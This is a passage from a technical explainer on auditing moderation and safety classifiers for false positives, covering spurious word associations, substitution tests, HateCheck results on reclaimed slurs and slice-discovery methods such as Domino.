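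GLiGuard predicts whether a prompt is safe and separately predicts a harm category. It labels the prompt unsafe if either prediction indicates harm, which makes false positives more likely. Adding this rule raised F1 on one set of clearly harmful prompts from 93.4% to 97.7%, but lowered it on OpenAI's moderation dataset from 73.0% to 69.0%.

### Disputed labels

Some apparent false positives may be correct flags on mislabelled prompts. Zaratiana and colleagues found that GLiGuard had flagged "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?", which was labelled safe in its dataset. GLiGuard also flagged questions with the same label about a fatal dose and whether a tied-up body would float. The researchers argue that these flags were right and that the model's true false positive rate is lower than its benchmark results indicate.

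That is plausible, but the researchers were judging their own model and did not count the disputed cases, so nobody can use their analysis to correct the rate. Some of the labels may also make sense in context. The researchers note that annotators of one dataset had judged short messages as part of longer conversations, which could explain why some innocent-looking messages were labelled unsafe. Context could also explain why some alarming-looking messages were labelled safe. The question about the floating body, for example, would be harmless if earlier messages had shown that the user was writing a crime novel.

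Hu's check of the Safety-Flag labels gives the argument some independent support. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabelled 25 texts from each of six collections without seeing the original labels. On the Aegis collection, their labels matched each other closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.91) but matched the original labels less well (0.68 and 0.61). But on XSTest, their labels matched every original label they checked, so disputed labels are unlikely to explain many of the false positives there.

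## Searching a classifier for suspicious words

XSTest covers only the alarming words that its creators thought of, such as "kill". An auditor who has never heard of a munch would not write a test sentence about one. To find unfamiliar words to test, the auditor can search the training data, the classifier's past mistakes or its internal activity.

### Comparing word rankings across datasets

The simplest search ranks every word in the training data by its pointwise mutual information with the harmful label. But real insults fill the top of the list. When Ravuru and Srivastava ranked the words in CivilComments, a public collection of online comments, the top ten were all insults. None of them named any of the eight demographic groups labelled in the collection, although mentions of several of those groups also predicted toxicity.

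In their own method, a language model read unlabelled comments and proposed 1,695 patterns, each written as a short test a computer could run. They kept ten whose association with a label held up in a second part of the data. These covered six of the eight groups. One was frequent use of the word "you", which an auditor looking for alarming vocabulary would probably miss.

A second dataset can help separate insults from words that predict abuse only because of how the data was collected. An insult should predict abuse almost anywhere, whereas "football" predicted it in one Twitter dataset because of how the dataset's creators had searched for tweets. A word linked to harm in only one dataset is therefore suspect.

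Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, turned this idea into a procedure for classifiers that judge whether reviews are positive. They estimated each word's importance from the classifier's attention weights, which control how much each token contributes to the model's summary of a text. They did this on two datasets, rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1, and subtracted:

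difference(*w*) = importance of *w* in dataset A − importance of *w* in dataset B

"Spielberg" may matter in film reviews but not in restaurant reviews, so its importance differs greatly between the two. The same is true of "delicious", even though it is good evidence about a restaurant. The researchers therefore added a substitution test to weed out words like "delicious". In moderation, a threat in one forum's slang would look as suspicious as the forum's harmless jargon if judged by this difference alone.

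### Words tied to hate on four platforms

The rule also misses words that are spurious everywhere. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, compared more than 130,000 posts in hate speech datasets from Reddit, Twitter, the lightly moderated network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They chose datasets whose creators had not used keyword searches to find posts.

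For each platform, they calculated how strongly every token was associated with the hateful label. They then rescaled the scores, took logarithms and averaged them across platforms, which lowered the ranking of words strongly associated with the label on only one platform. "RT", the marker for a retweet, ranked third on Twitter but dropped out of the overall top ten, which included "jews", "women" and "people". Averaging works well for finding widespread associations, but it would also lower the ranking of words specific to a single horror forum.

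Ramponi and Tonelli sorted the words into four classes. They called a word authentic if it could be useful evidence of hate, and spurious if it should not predict hate.

| | Related to a minority identity | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | Slurs, including reclaimed ones | Swear words, "kill", "idiots" |
| Spurious | "muslim", "gay", "women" | "people", "streets", "RT" |

Two annotators experienced in hate speech work classified the 200 highest-ranked tokens after seeing each in five randomly chosen posts. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.69 at first and 0.83 after they discussed their differences. Some of the remaining disagreements were about word fragments, and others were real differences of interpretation.

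They agreed that 122 of the 200 tokens were spurious, and 40 of those related to identity. The other 82 included many word endings, but also "burn", "murdered", "death" and "sex". This is some direct evidence that words for violence and sex can be associated with a hateful label without indicating hate. However, "kill" and "rape" ended up in the authentic class, along with reclaimed slurs. An auditor who tested only the spurious words would skip some of the words most likely to cause false positives for horror fans and queer speakers.

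To see whether the lists were useful, the researchers replaced the spurious tokens in the training data with a placeholder, retrained BERT, and tested it on the platforms it had not been trained on. Replacing the identity words cut the average false positive rate from 23.6% to 11.8%, while F1 fell from 64.0% to 62.0%. Replacing the other 82 tokens left the false positive rate almost unchanged, at 23.2%. But the researchers measured false positives only on posts that mentioned an identity group, so the result is weak evidence about harmless posts containing "burn" or "death".

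Whoever sorts such a list also has to know what the words mean. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020), Wang and Culotta had two people label strongly associated words as spurious or genuine, including words from toxic comments and tweets. The two agreed on 96% of the words, and most of their disagreements were due to differences in their knowledge of slang and abbreviations, which are both likely to be common in a subculture's vocabulary.

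Wang and Culotta also trained a program to do the sorting. It matched each sentence containing a word with the most similar sentence without it. If the paired sentences usually had the same label, the word was probably spurious. The program separated spurious words from genuine ones moderately well, with an AUC between 0.66 and 0.82.

### Stripping a text down to its key words

An auditor can also start from a high-scoring text and find out how little of it is enough to keep the score high. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI did this with input reduction, which removes tokens one at a time, usually starting with the token whose removal changes the prediction least. They ran it on their training data until the prediction fell below 0.8. The horror fan's sentence about the actor who could "gut a victim on screen" might shrink to "gut a victim", which would show that the classifier could give a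 high score without any mention of film.

On average, the procedure cut a text from 722.3 characters to 15.9, or about 2%. Two or three words were typically enough to keep the score high. Such a score can be correct, since one short threat can make a long message harmful. The team therefore had to decide whether the remaining fragments, which it called key tokens, justified the score.

It compared them with keyword lists and the output of other companies' classifiers, and inferred that about 97% were unsafe. Staff reviewed the remaining 3% by hand and found that full stops sometimes contributed to the score, that some long fragments looked like memorised training examples, and that a sexual insult written with spaces between its letters had shrunk to the meaningless "e s".

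The 97% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If "gut" is on the keyword list, the list will confirm it as unsafe, whatever the original text was about. Another company's classifier may do the same if its developers collected threats in a similar way. The manual review covered only the fragments that these checks had failed to confirm, so reviewers would never have seen a shortcut shared by all the systems.

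Newer guard models share some weaknesses of this kind. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a test on harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection, in which someone tries to override a chatbot's instructions. A guard called Granite flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.5%, and Llama Guard 4's from 0% to 2.7%. ShieldGemma flagged none, though it had missed half of the harmful texts in Hu's comparison. It is unclear from the published rates whether the guards flagged the same prompts, but the results are a reason not to stop suspecting a word merely because several guards agree about it.

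### Starting from past mistakes

Twitter's staff used a more direct method and looked for words that predicted a classifier's errors. In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022) audited a model that scored English tweets for "marginal abuse", meaning abuse too mild to break Twitter's rules. A high score could stop Twitter from recommending a tweet to people who did not follow its author, but it did not get the tweet removed.

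The team used tweets that human annotators had reviewed between April and August 2021. Five annotators labeled each tweet, and the majority decided the final label. Some of the tweets were a random sample weighted by views. Others had high abuse scores or seemed likely to be reported, which gave the team more false positives to study than a random sample alone would have.

They then trained a second, much simpler model to predict whether a tweet was a false positive of the first. This model gave each word a weight, and the words with the largest weights best predicted a mistaken flag. The team examined the top 350 of the model's 6,313 words and grouped them by theme.

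The list included group names from earlier audits, such as "gay" and "muslim", and new ones, such as "islam" and "girl". It also had reclaimed slurs, countries, politicians and sexual terms, such as "virgin" and "lick". The team did not have to decide beforehand which communities to study, and used no data on the writers' race or gender.

Of the terms in this audit, the sexual ones are the closest to fetish vocabulary. Sexual words predicted mistaken flags, but Yee and colleagues did not break the errors down by community. When they later tried to repair the model, they left sexual and political terms for future work.

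They also used tweets from 2022 to check how badly the model handled the keywords they did pursue. For each keyword, they measured how often the model scored an abusive tweet without the word above a harmless tweet with it. The results for the best and worst keywords differed by 0.317 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a keyword's place on the list was not enough to judge how well the model handled it.

This search could easily miss problems that affect small communities. To keep the second model manageable, the team dropped any word that appeared in fewer than about one tweet in 5,000, and "munch" in its fetish sense might well be rarer than that. Yee and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds the most widespread problems and may miss serious ones in smaller groups. The method also relies on annotators' labels, so if they mistook a community's slang for abuse, the classifier's flags would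 count as correct and the audit would not identify the slang as a source of error.

### Searching without human labels

Few auditors have a large supply of labelled posts from the communities they want to check. Ghosh, Baker and colleagues (2021) did without them in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, using Perspective's own scores to divide tweets into toxic and non-toxic. They collected 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines.

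For each country, the researchers looked for words that were unusually common in its high-scoring tweets compared with its other tweets. To filter out swear words known around the world, which would otherwise have dominated the list, they kept only words that were also more common in that country's high-scoring tweets than in those of the other countries. This left hundreds of words per country, from 260 for Jamaica to 666 for India.

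The sample of words printed for the Philippines includes "stans", "antis" and "sasaeng", all terms from K-pop fandom (a sasaeng is a fan who stalks a star). So a search by country turned up a fan community's vocabulary without targeting it. This doesn't show that the words raised Perspective's scores, since fans may have used them in heated arguments.

To separate the two possibilities, Ghosh and colleagues replaced "person" with each noun or name in 33 template sentences and grouped the words by how the scores changed. In the Indian data, one group contained mostly words such as "muslim", "indian" and "feminist", which raised the scores of many sentences. Another group, which barely affected the scores, contained harmless words but also local insults that Perspective had apparently not learned.

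The researchers then collected five ratings of how offensive each of 250 words was from people in the relevant country. Indian raters found the first group no more offensive than the second, which supports the view that Perspective was wrong about many words in the first group. Nigerian raters did find the first group on their own list more offensive. An outsider judging the Nigerian list by intuition could have called some of Perspective's scores mistakes when local people would not.

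Ghosh and colleagues also ran the search with their own model, trained on public data from Jigsaw, the maker of Perspective. It produced 150 suspicious words, all of which were also on Perspective's list. If OpenAI's check had relied on two classifiers this closely related, their agreement would have added little evidence.

The same design could work for subcultures. An auditor could replace the seven countries with forums for horror, kink, gaming and gardening, and look for words that are unusually common in each forum's high-scoring posts. The auditor would need to know which forums to include, but not what their members' words mean. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

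### Looking inside the classifier

Attribution methods estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction. *DBR* (2025) uses integrated gradients, which moves step by step from a blank input to the real text and adds up each word's effect on the prediction along the way. The paper then treats the words with the highest totals as shortcuts. In moderation, a high total does not always indicate a shortcut, because some words should contribute a lot, such as "gut" in "on Friday I will gut you."

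Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, studied a shortcut they had planted themselves. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added one actor's name to a few negative training reviews and another's to a few positive ones. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained these names, inserting the first actor's name into positive test reviews lowered accuracy on them from 84% to 54%.

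A weaker association also lowered accuracy. When a name appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews (about 25) and 80% of those had the same label, accuracy fell by four percentage points on reviews where the name appeared with the opposite label. The invented "macabre" example has the same 80% skew.

Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect to a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. These heads responded to the name and pushed the prediction towards a label before the model had processed the whole review. The researchers then built an attribution method that links the contributions of such heads to individual words. However, an auditor of a real classifier has no planted name to check the results against, and the researchers note that attribution methods often disagree about the same text.

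Chew and colleagues proposed looking instead at how a word's nearest neighbours change during fine-tuning. If "macabre" started out near "eerie" and ended up near "murderer", it would be a candidate for a false association. This method requires the original pretrained model but no second dataset.

A sparse autoencoder can reveal patterns broader than a single word. It is a second network that learns to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, each ideally matching a recognisable concept. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on a news-topic classifier. The classifier represented each token as 768 numbers, which the autoencoder described using 8 of 6,144 possible features.

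Their tool collects all the texts that activate a feature and counts how the classifier handled them. A user can then rank the features by one kind of error, such as technology articles that the classifier mistook for business news. An auditor of a safety classifier could look for the features with the largest share of benign texts flagged as violent. If one of those features responded to undead creatures in general, it would lead the auditor to words like "reanimation" that they had not thought to test.

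This idea is promising for moderation but has not yet been tested there. Five doctoral students tried the tool and found the rankings helpful. But they saw only short snippets, and for some features with high error rates they could not tell whether the classifier or the label was wrong. Some also doubted the quality of the features, several of which had no clear meaning.

Features of this kind have exposed a spurious cue in at least one dataset. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a feature that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to punctuation. The machine-written texts in the dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. An ordinary classifier trained on the same data would also have revealed this cue.

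Internal features can also carry a shortcut. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and found that they wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) builds a toxicity detector from whichever features are much more active on toxic text than on clean text, without interpreting them first. If the toxic examples contained a lot of one community's slang, a feature for that slang could become part of the detector. An auditor could at least trace each flag to a feature and a token, which is much harder with an ordinary classifier.

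### What a list of words leaves open

Even the strongest association on a list may have no influence on the classifier. In Ravuru and Srivastava's earlier test on pairs of sentences, neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on the pattern most strongly associated with a label. Lists from errors or attributions are closer to the model's behaviour, but they can also include words that don't influence it. For example, "virgin" could predict Twitter's mistakes because it tends to appear alongside another word that causes them.

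A pattern's large influence on a classifier doesn't prove that anything is wrong. In CivilComments, the pattern with the greatest effect was the use of words such as "idiot" and "stupid". When Ravuru and Srivastava edited them out, along with any other listed patterns in the same comment, BERT's estimated probability of toxicity fell by 67 percentage points. Under a rule against insults, much of that drop may be correct. To find out whether a classifier misuses "gut", an auditor has to replace the word in whole sentences and know which of the resulting texts should be flagged under a stated policy.

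## Testing with substituted words and matched pairs

A substitution test replaces one word in a text and leaves the rest unchanged. If the score changes but the correct label doesn't, the classifier is giving the word weight that the policy does not justify. The auditor needs only the scores, so outsiders can test a commercial system this way. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often relied on group names, such as "black", to predict hate.

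### The counterfactual token fairness gap

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, expressed the result of such a test as a single number. The auditor starts with a list of words and makes every permitted copy *x*′ of a text *x* by swapping a listed word for another one on the list. The counterfactual token fairness gap is the average absolute difference between the score of the original and the scores of the copies:

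gap(*x*) = mean of |*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′)| over all permitted copies *x*′

In an invented example, a classifier gives "I collect macabre dolls" a violence score of 0.71. Replacing "macabre" with "antique", "wooden" or "knitted" lowers the score to 0.08, 0.11 and 0.09 respectively, an average drop of about 0.62. None of the four sentences is a threat, so a classifier enforcing a rule against threats should score them almost the same.

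Garg and colleagues trained a small neural network on Wikipedia comments. It gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. When they swapped 35 group terms in harmless comments from another forum, the score changed by an average of 0.140. These results show that the fault can occur, but they give little evidence of how common it is in current classifiers.

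A large gap does not show which word is at fault. The same network gave the sentence a score of 0.28 with "Jewish", 0.46 with "Muslim" and 0.04 with "Christian". If these three words, "gay" and "straight" are the only ones permitted, the gap is 0.78 for "gay" but also 0.42 for "straight", even though the network scored the "straight" sentence correctly. An auditor looking for over-flagging should therefore also record the sign of each difference. The doll sentence, for example, scores 0.62 higher with "macabre" than it does on average with the replacements.

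A small gap does not prove that a classifier is accurate either, because a classifier that gave every text a score of 1 would have a gap of zero. Garg and colleagues treat the gap as a complement to equality of odds, which compares error rates between groups, because a classifier can pass either test and fail the other.

### Pairs that deserve different labels

Some substitutions change the correct label. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People often use the first as an insult but rarely the second, so a classifier can be right to score them differently. The researchers call such a pair an asymmetric counterfactual.

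The researchers concentrated on comments that people had judged harmless, to avoid most of the pairs in which replacing the group name changes whether the comment is toxic. In a toxic comment, the group name may be part of what makes the comment toxic, so replacing it could make the comment harmless. Some of the average gap of 0.241 on toxic comments may therefore have been justified. Harmless comments can still produce such pairs. For example, the researchers point out that a harmless mention of "black power" can become toxic if "white" replaces "black".

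Substituting a violent word can also change a text's meaning. For example, replacing "hug" with "gut" turns "On Friday I will hug you" into a threat. The auditor therefore has to label both texts under the stated policy, preferably before seeing the classifier's scores.

### Unnatural sentences and words with several senses

Swapping a word can also produce an implausible sentence, and the classifier may react to the oddity instead of the new word. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) gives the example of a statue of Christ in a church, where changing only the name puts a statue of Vishnu in the church.

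In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) found similar problems when they swapped group terms in Dutch posts. One method turned "speak Dutch" into "speak Latina". Another kept only the copies to which GPT-2, a language model, assigned at least as high a probability as the original. It still accepted adjectives with the wrong endings and a copy that changed "coming out as female" to "coming out as young". An automatic filter can reduce the number of bad sentences, but a person still has to check the ones it keeps.

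Words with several senses cause further errors. A program that replaces "munch" with "meet-up" would handle "We're hosting a munch on Thursday" correctly but turn "I munch crisps during films" into nonsense. Garg and colleagues left this problem to future work, along with texts that refer to the same group in several ways.

### Replacing several words at once

Testing one word at a time can miss an association when a text contains several suspicious words. In the invented word-based classifier described earlier, the odds of harm started at 1 to 4 and "macabre" multiplied them by 16. If "ghoulish" and "entrails" have the same effect, a film review containing all three words has odds of 1,024 to 1, or a score of 0.999.

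Replacing one of the three words with a neutral word lowers the odds to 64 to 1, a score of 0.985. This is only 0.014 below the original score, so the classifier appears to pass the test. But replacing all three words lowers the score to 0.2.

Lohia's method replaces words both separately and in combination. From "She is going to church", it produces one version with "he", another with "temple" and a third with both. A grammar checker and language models then remove unrealistic sentences. The method does not combine replacements from independent clauses, because Lohia considers those copies redundant. A test that follows this rule could miss the effect in the film review if each gory word were in its own clause.

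Lohia also replaces some words that strongly influence the classifier with their opposites, such as "polite" with "rude", and gives the new sentence the original's label. This can create an asymmetric counterfactual, because calling someone rude may be toxic even though calling them polite is not.

### Generated rewrites

A language model can rewrite the whole text instead. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, gave Google's LaMDA model harmless comments with instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". In one comment, the model changed headscarves to yarmulkes and a Muslim woman to a Jewish man. A simple word list would produce these changes only if someone had thought to include religious clothing.

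The researchers then rated the results and accepted a rewrite if it was fluent, no longer referred to the group, deserved the same label and stayed reasonably close to the original meaning. For comments about Islam, they accepted 62% of the rewrites, compared with 84.5% of the copies made with Christian terms from a word list and 33% of the copies made by deleting the listed words.

Word swaps lost that advantage on other topics. For comments about transgender people, the researchers accepted 36% of the rewrites and 35% of the swaps, though they tried the swaps on only 20 comments. Swapping was difficult partly because a phrase like "cisgender athletes" still alludes to transgender people, since writers seldom specify that athletes are cisgender in any other context.

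Rewrites may still reveal more about the classifier than swaps do. For accepted copies of comments about Islam, rewriting lowered Perspective's toxicity score by 0.15 on average and swapping by 0.08. Fryer and colleagues suggest that Perspective may react to religion in general, in which case swapping one religion for another would hide much of the effect. But the two averages cover partly different comments, so the difference could also reflect which comments each method handled well. Similarly, an audit that replaced "macabre" only with "ghoulish" could miss a reaction to horror in general.

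### Keeping the word and changing the meaning

The reverse test keeps the suspicious word and changes how the text uses it. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 29 sets of short test cases for hate speech classifiers, 18 hateful and 11 harmless. The researchers chose what to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. They wrote each harmless case as a close contrast to a hateful one. For example, "We fought hard for queer rights" contrasts with a sentence that uses "queer" as an insult.

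Five trained annotators labelled every case. The researchers dropped any case that fewer than four of them labelled as intended, along with other cases from the same template, which left 3,728. They then tested two BERT models, each trained on a different collection of tweets, and two commercial products, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of cases each classified correctly.

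| Test | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful slurs | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Harmless senses of slur words | 66.7 | 70.0 | 63.3 | 33.3 |
| Hate with profanity | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| Harmless profanity | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |

All four models did badly on reclaimed slurs and almost perfectly on harmless profanity. The BERT models and Perspective could evidently tell hateful swearing from harmless swearing, but they did not do the same for slurs. SiftNinja's perfect score on harmless profanity means little, because it missed nearly all the hate that contained profanity. Yet it flagged more than 80% of the reclaimed slurs, which suggests it relied heavily on the slurs themselves.

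The averages hide large differences between words. The first BERT model correctly allowed 89.5% of the cases with a reclaimed form of the n-word but none of those with "queer" or two anti-gay slurs. The second BERT model and Perspective flagged all of the n-word cases. Each slur had only 15 to 19 cases, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. An audit of horror vocabulary should likewise report results for each word.

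Passing HateCheck shows only that a model lacks the particular weaknesses HateCheck tests for. Röttger and colleagues suggested adding cases in more community-specific language, but simply translating existing cases may not work. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), for example, omits reclaimed slurs because most of its languages have no direct equivalents.

### Newer results

Newer models vary widely on these tests. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that Llama-3 misclassified 70.7% of HateCheck's reclaimed slurs but only 5.7% of its harmless profanity, averaged over several definitions of hate speech.

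Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems on HateCheck. The smallest Qwen3Guard model flagged 52% of the reclaimed slurs. Across a broader set of harmless English cases, it flagged 41%, while a larger version flagged 26% and also missed less of the implicit hate. PolyGuard, another guard model, flagged 61%. The guard models were working outside their intended task, which is to judge requests to chatbots. All three researchers have ties to a company developing an alternative approach.

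Four current language models did much better when Wang and Song (2026) tested them in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. Each had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases) above 95%, although newer models may have seen HateCheck in training because it has been public for years. Changing only the group name still changed at least one decision in 0.9% to 10.5% of the hateful templates, depending on the model. For example, two models were more likely to miss hate directed at women.

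Wang and Song also show why test sentences need to be matched across groups. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups, and statements containing them accounted for 8 of the model's 13 false positives about Black people. When the researchers compared sentences that were identical except for the group named, the rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points above the average for the other groups, with the low end of the margin of error just above zero. Most of the original difference therefore came from the slurs rather than the name of the group.

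Real posts are harder to classify than HateCheck's short, clear cases. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models, four of them built for moderation, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Members of the affected communities had labelled about 59% of the uses as reclaimed. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one. All eight models agreed poorly with the community's majority label (Cohen's kappa between −0.10 and 0.30). Perspective, which is being retired, also performed poorly.

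Part of the disagreement may come from the instructions. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the community, but the basic prompt for the models did not mention this. A more detailed prompt that added this assumption and definitions of both uses improved some models and made others worse. Separately, Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma that reclaimed language did not violate its policy. Its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so some of the drop came from the model becoming more lenient overall.

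Chance and Chang expect similar failures with other community language, such as "shade" in queer slang, but they did not test it.

### Adapting the tests to subculture vocabulary

No one appears to have published a substitution audit of horror or fetish vocabulary. The procedure described here adapts methods that researchers have used for group names and slurs.

An auditor would first ask community members which words they use and what those words mean to them. Bauer and colleagues built their list of 85 terms for the Netherlands. They included "Moroccan", which a list made for the United States might omit, and left out "Sikh" as irrelevant to Dutch hate speech. Members of a kink forum could similarly add "munch" and explain when it refers to a meet-up.

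Replacement words need to be chosen as carefully as the originals. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) warns that swapping one name for another also changes its frequency, length, spelling and division into tokens. "Macabre" is rarer than "wooden", for instance, so a classifier might be reacting partly to the word's rarity. The auditor should include adjectives of similar frequency that fit the grammar and keep the meaning as close as the label allows. Several replacements are better than one, because no word will match "macabre" in every respect. A separate set of horror words, such as "eerie", could help show whether the classifier reacts only to "macabre" or to horror words in general.

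Templates such as "I collect ___ dolls" make it easy to change only the word being tested. But real posts also contain film titles, jokes and other gory words, so the audit should use both templates and real posts. It also needs many different sentences. Sabadin and colleagues found that the number of templates, rather than the number of cases made from them, limited the precision of one of their main comparisons. Community members should check that the altered posts still sound natural.

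The audit should also include contrast cases, such as "He will gut the counsellor in the sequel" and "I will gut you on Friday". Otherwise, a classifier could do well while ignoring the word "gut" and missing the threat.

Finally, the auditor should examine decisions as well as scores. With a threshold of 0.8, the operator would leave up all four versions of the doll sentence despite the 0.62 gap in their scores. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would flag only the version with "macabre". Fryer and colleagues recommend looking at all score changes anyway, because operators choose different thresholds and a large change can reveal a problem before it affects users.

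Lohia measures changed decisions with a flip rate, the share of original texts for which at least one copy gets a different decision. This rate tends to rise as the auditor tries more copies, so comparing classifiers by flip rate is fair only if they receive the same copies. The flip rate also counts changes in both directions. To measure over-flagging, an auditor can subtract the number of changes in one direction from the number in the other. If a classifier flags 30 of 200 benign sentences only when they contain "macabre" and 4 only when they contain the replacement, the word raises the false positive rate by 26 / 200, or 13 percentage points.

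## Slice discovery: finding groups of errors that nobody has named

Slice discovery searches for groups of similar texts that the classifier often gets wrong. It doesn't need a known word to replace, as a substitution test does, and it can find errors spread over many rare words, which a search for suspicious words can miss. For example, horror fans might have one post wrongly removed for "entrails", another for "kill count" and a third for "best death in the sequel", with no phrase common enough to stand out.

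The auditor starts with a trained classifier and a set of labelled texts that were not used to train it. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, say that a classifier underperforms on a slice *S* if

accuracy(texts in *S*) < accuracy(texts outside *S*) − ε

where ε is the smallest gap worth reporting. The method must divide the texts into groups without being told what *S* is. It succeeds if, for every true slice, there is a group in which more than a chosen share of the texts belong to that slice.

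The group must be coherent as well as low in accuracy, meaning that a person could recognise what its members have in common. Without this requirement, the search could return all the classifier's mistakes as one group, which would have an accuracy of zero. An auditor interested in over-flagging can run the search on benign texts only, where accuracy is one minus the false positive rate.

Eyuboglu and colleagues distinguish three causes of bad slices, and all three could apply to harmless horror. Fan reviews may be rare in the training data, their vocabulary may correlate with the harmful label, or annotators may have mislabelled them more often than other texts.

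### Domino

Domino works in three steps. It first uses models to convert each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input's content. These models were trained on inputs paired with text, such as photographs with captions, so a picture and a phrase describing it get similar embeddings.

The second step fits a mixture model, which assumes that every example came from one of several hidden groups. Each group has its own typical embeddings, labels and predictions. The probability of an example under group *j* is

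P(*j*) × P(embedding | *j*) × P(label | *j*)^γ × P(prediction | *j*)^γ

The fitting procedure alternates between assigning examples to groups and updating the groups, to make the whole dataset as probable as possible. The exponent γ sets the weight of errors relative to content. Suppose a wrongly flagged film review lies equally close to two groups of the same size, both almost entirely benign, and the classifier flags 90% of one group and 5% of the other. With γ = 0, the review is equally likely to belong to either group. With γ = 1, the odds are 0.9 to 0.05, or 18 to 1, in favour of the group that is flagged more often.

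In the third step, Domino averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class, leaving what is unusual about the group. It then picks the phrase from a large list whose embedding is closest to the result.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings in which they already knew which slice the model did poorly on, many of them by altering the training data. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On everyday photographs, the phrase it ranked first described the slice correctly in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the cause of the errors.

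All the settings used photographs, medical scans or recordings of brain activity, so we can't infer from the 36% how often Domino would find a slice of forum posts. The problem definition and the mixture model both apply to text. The mixture model needs only embeddings, labels and predictions, so an outsider could use it on a commercial moderation service. The paired embeddings matter less for text, because an ordinary text model can compare a post with a description.

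When a spurious correlation caused the errors, the classifier's internal representations worked nearly as well as Domino's embeddings, probably because a classifier that relies on a cue has to represent it. On photographs with this kind of slice, a simple baseline that grouped examples by label and prediction did better than the mixture model. If one shortcut, such as a false word association, causes most of a classifier's false positives, the list of false positives may already be a good slice.

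### Results on text

*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) adapts the mixture model to text classifiers. Its method, Edisa, uses the distance between the label and the predicted probability, so it can separate a benign post that scores 0.95 from one that scores 0.55. To explain a slice, Edisa checks which of 38 features are unusually common there. These include sentence length, negation, religion and sexual orientation, but nothing like genre, so Edisa might group horror reviews together but couldn't identify them as horror.

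*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on moderation. Its method links each text to those closest in meaning, then selects a fixed share of the texts, favouring those with large errors and many links to each other. The researchers tested it and three older methods on a BERT model trained to detect toxicity in CivilComments, the dataset Ravuru and Srivastava also used.

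The model flagged 9.1% of all non-toxic comments, but 39.2% of those in the slice that the new method selected. In Domino's slice it flagged 12.1%, only slightly above average, and the other two methods chose slices where the model did better than average. An auditor who had tried only those two might have concluded that the model had no groups of errors.

The 39.2% applies to the comments that the algorithm selected, and an operator can do little with it until somebody works out what those comments have in common. Yu and colleagues did this for a slice of toxic comments that the model classified with 25.2% accuracy. They gave ChatGPT ten comments from the slice and ten other toxic comments and asked for the main difference. It described the slice as detailed discussions that defended marginalised groups. The researchers read the comments, agreed that most were positive about minorities,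 and concluded that the model tends to treat such comments as harmless even when they are toxic. Ten comments is a small sample, but the slice is a group of a toxicity classifier's errors that nobody had named in a word list.

### Grouping errors by their source in the training data

A classifier can mislabel two similar reviews for different reasons. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) defines a slice as coherent if its errors have the same cause in the training data.

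They start from influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test example *z* would change if developers removed a training example *z*′ and retrained the model:

influence(*z*′, *z*) = ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

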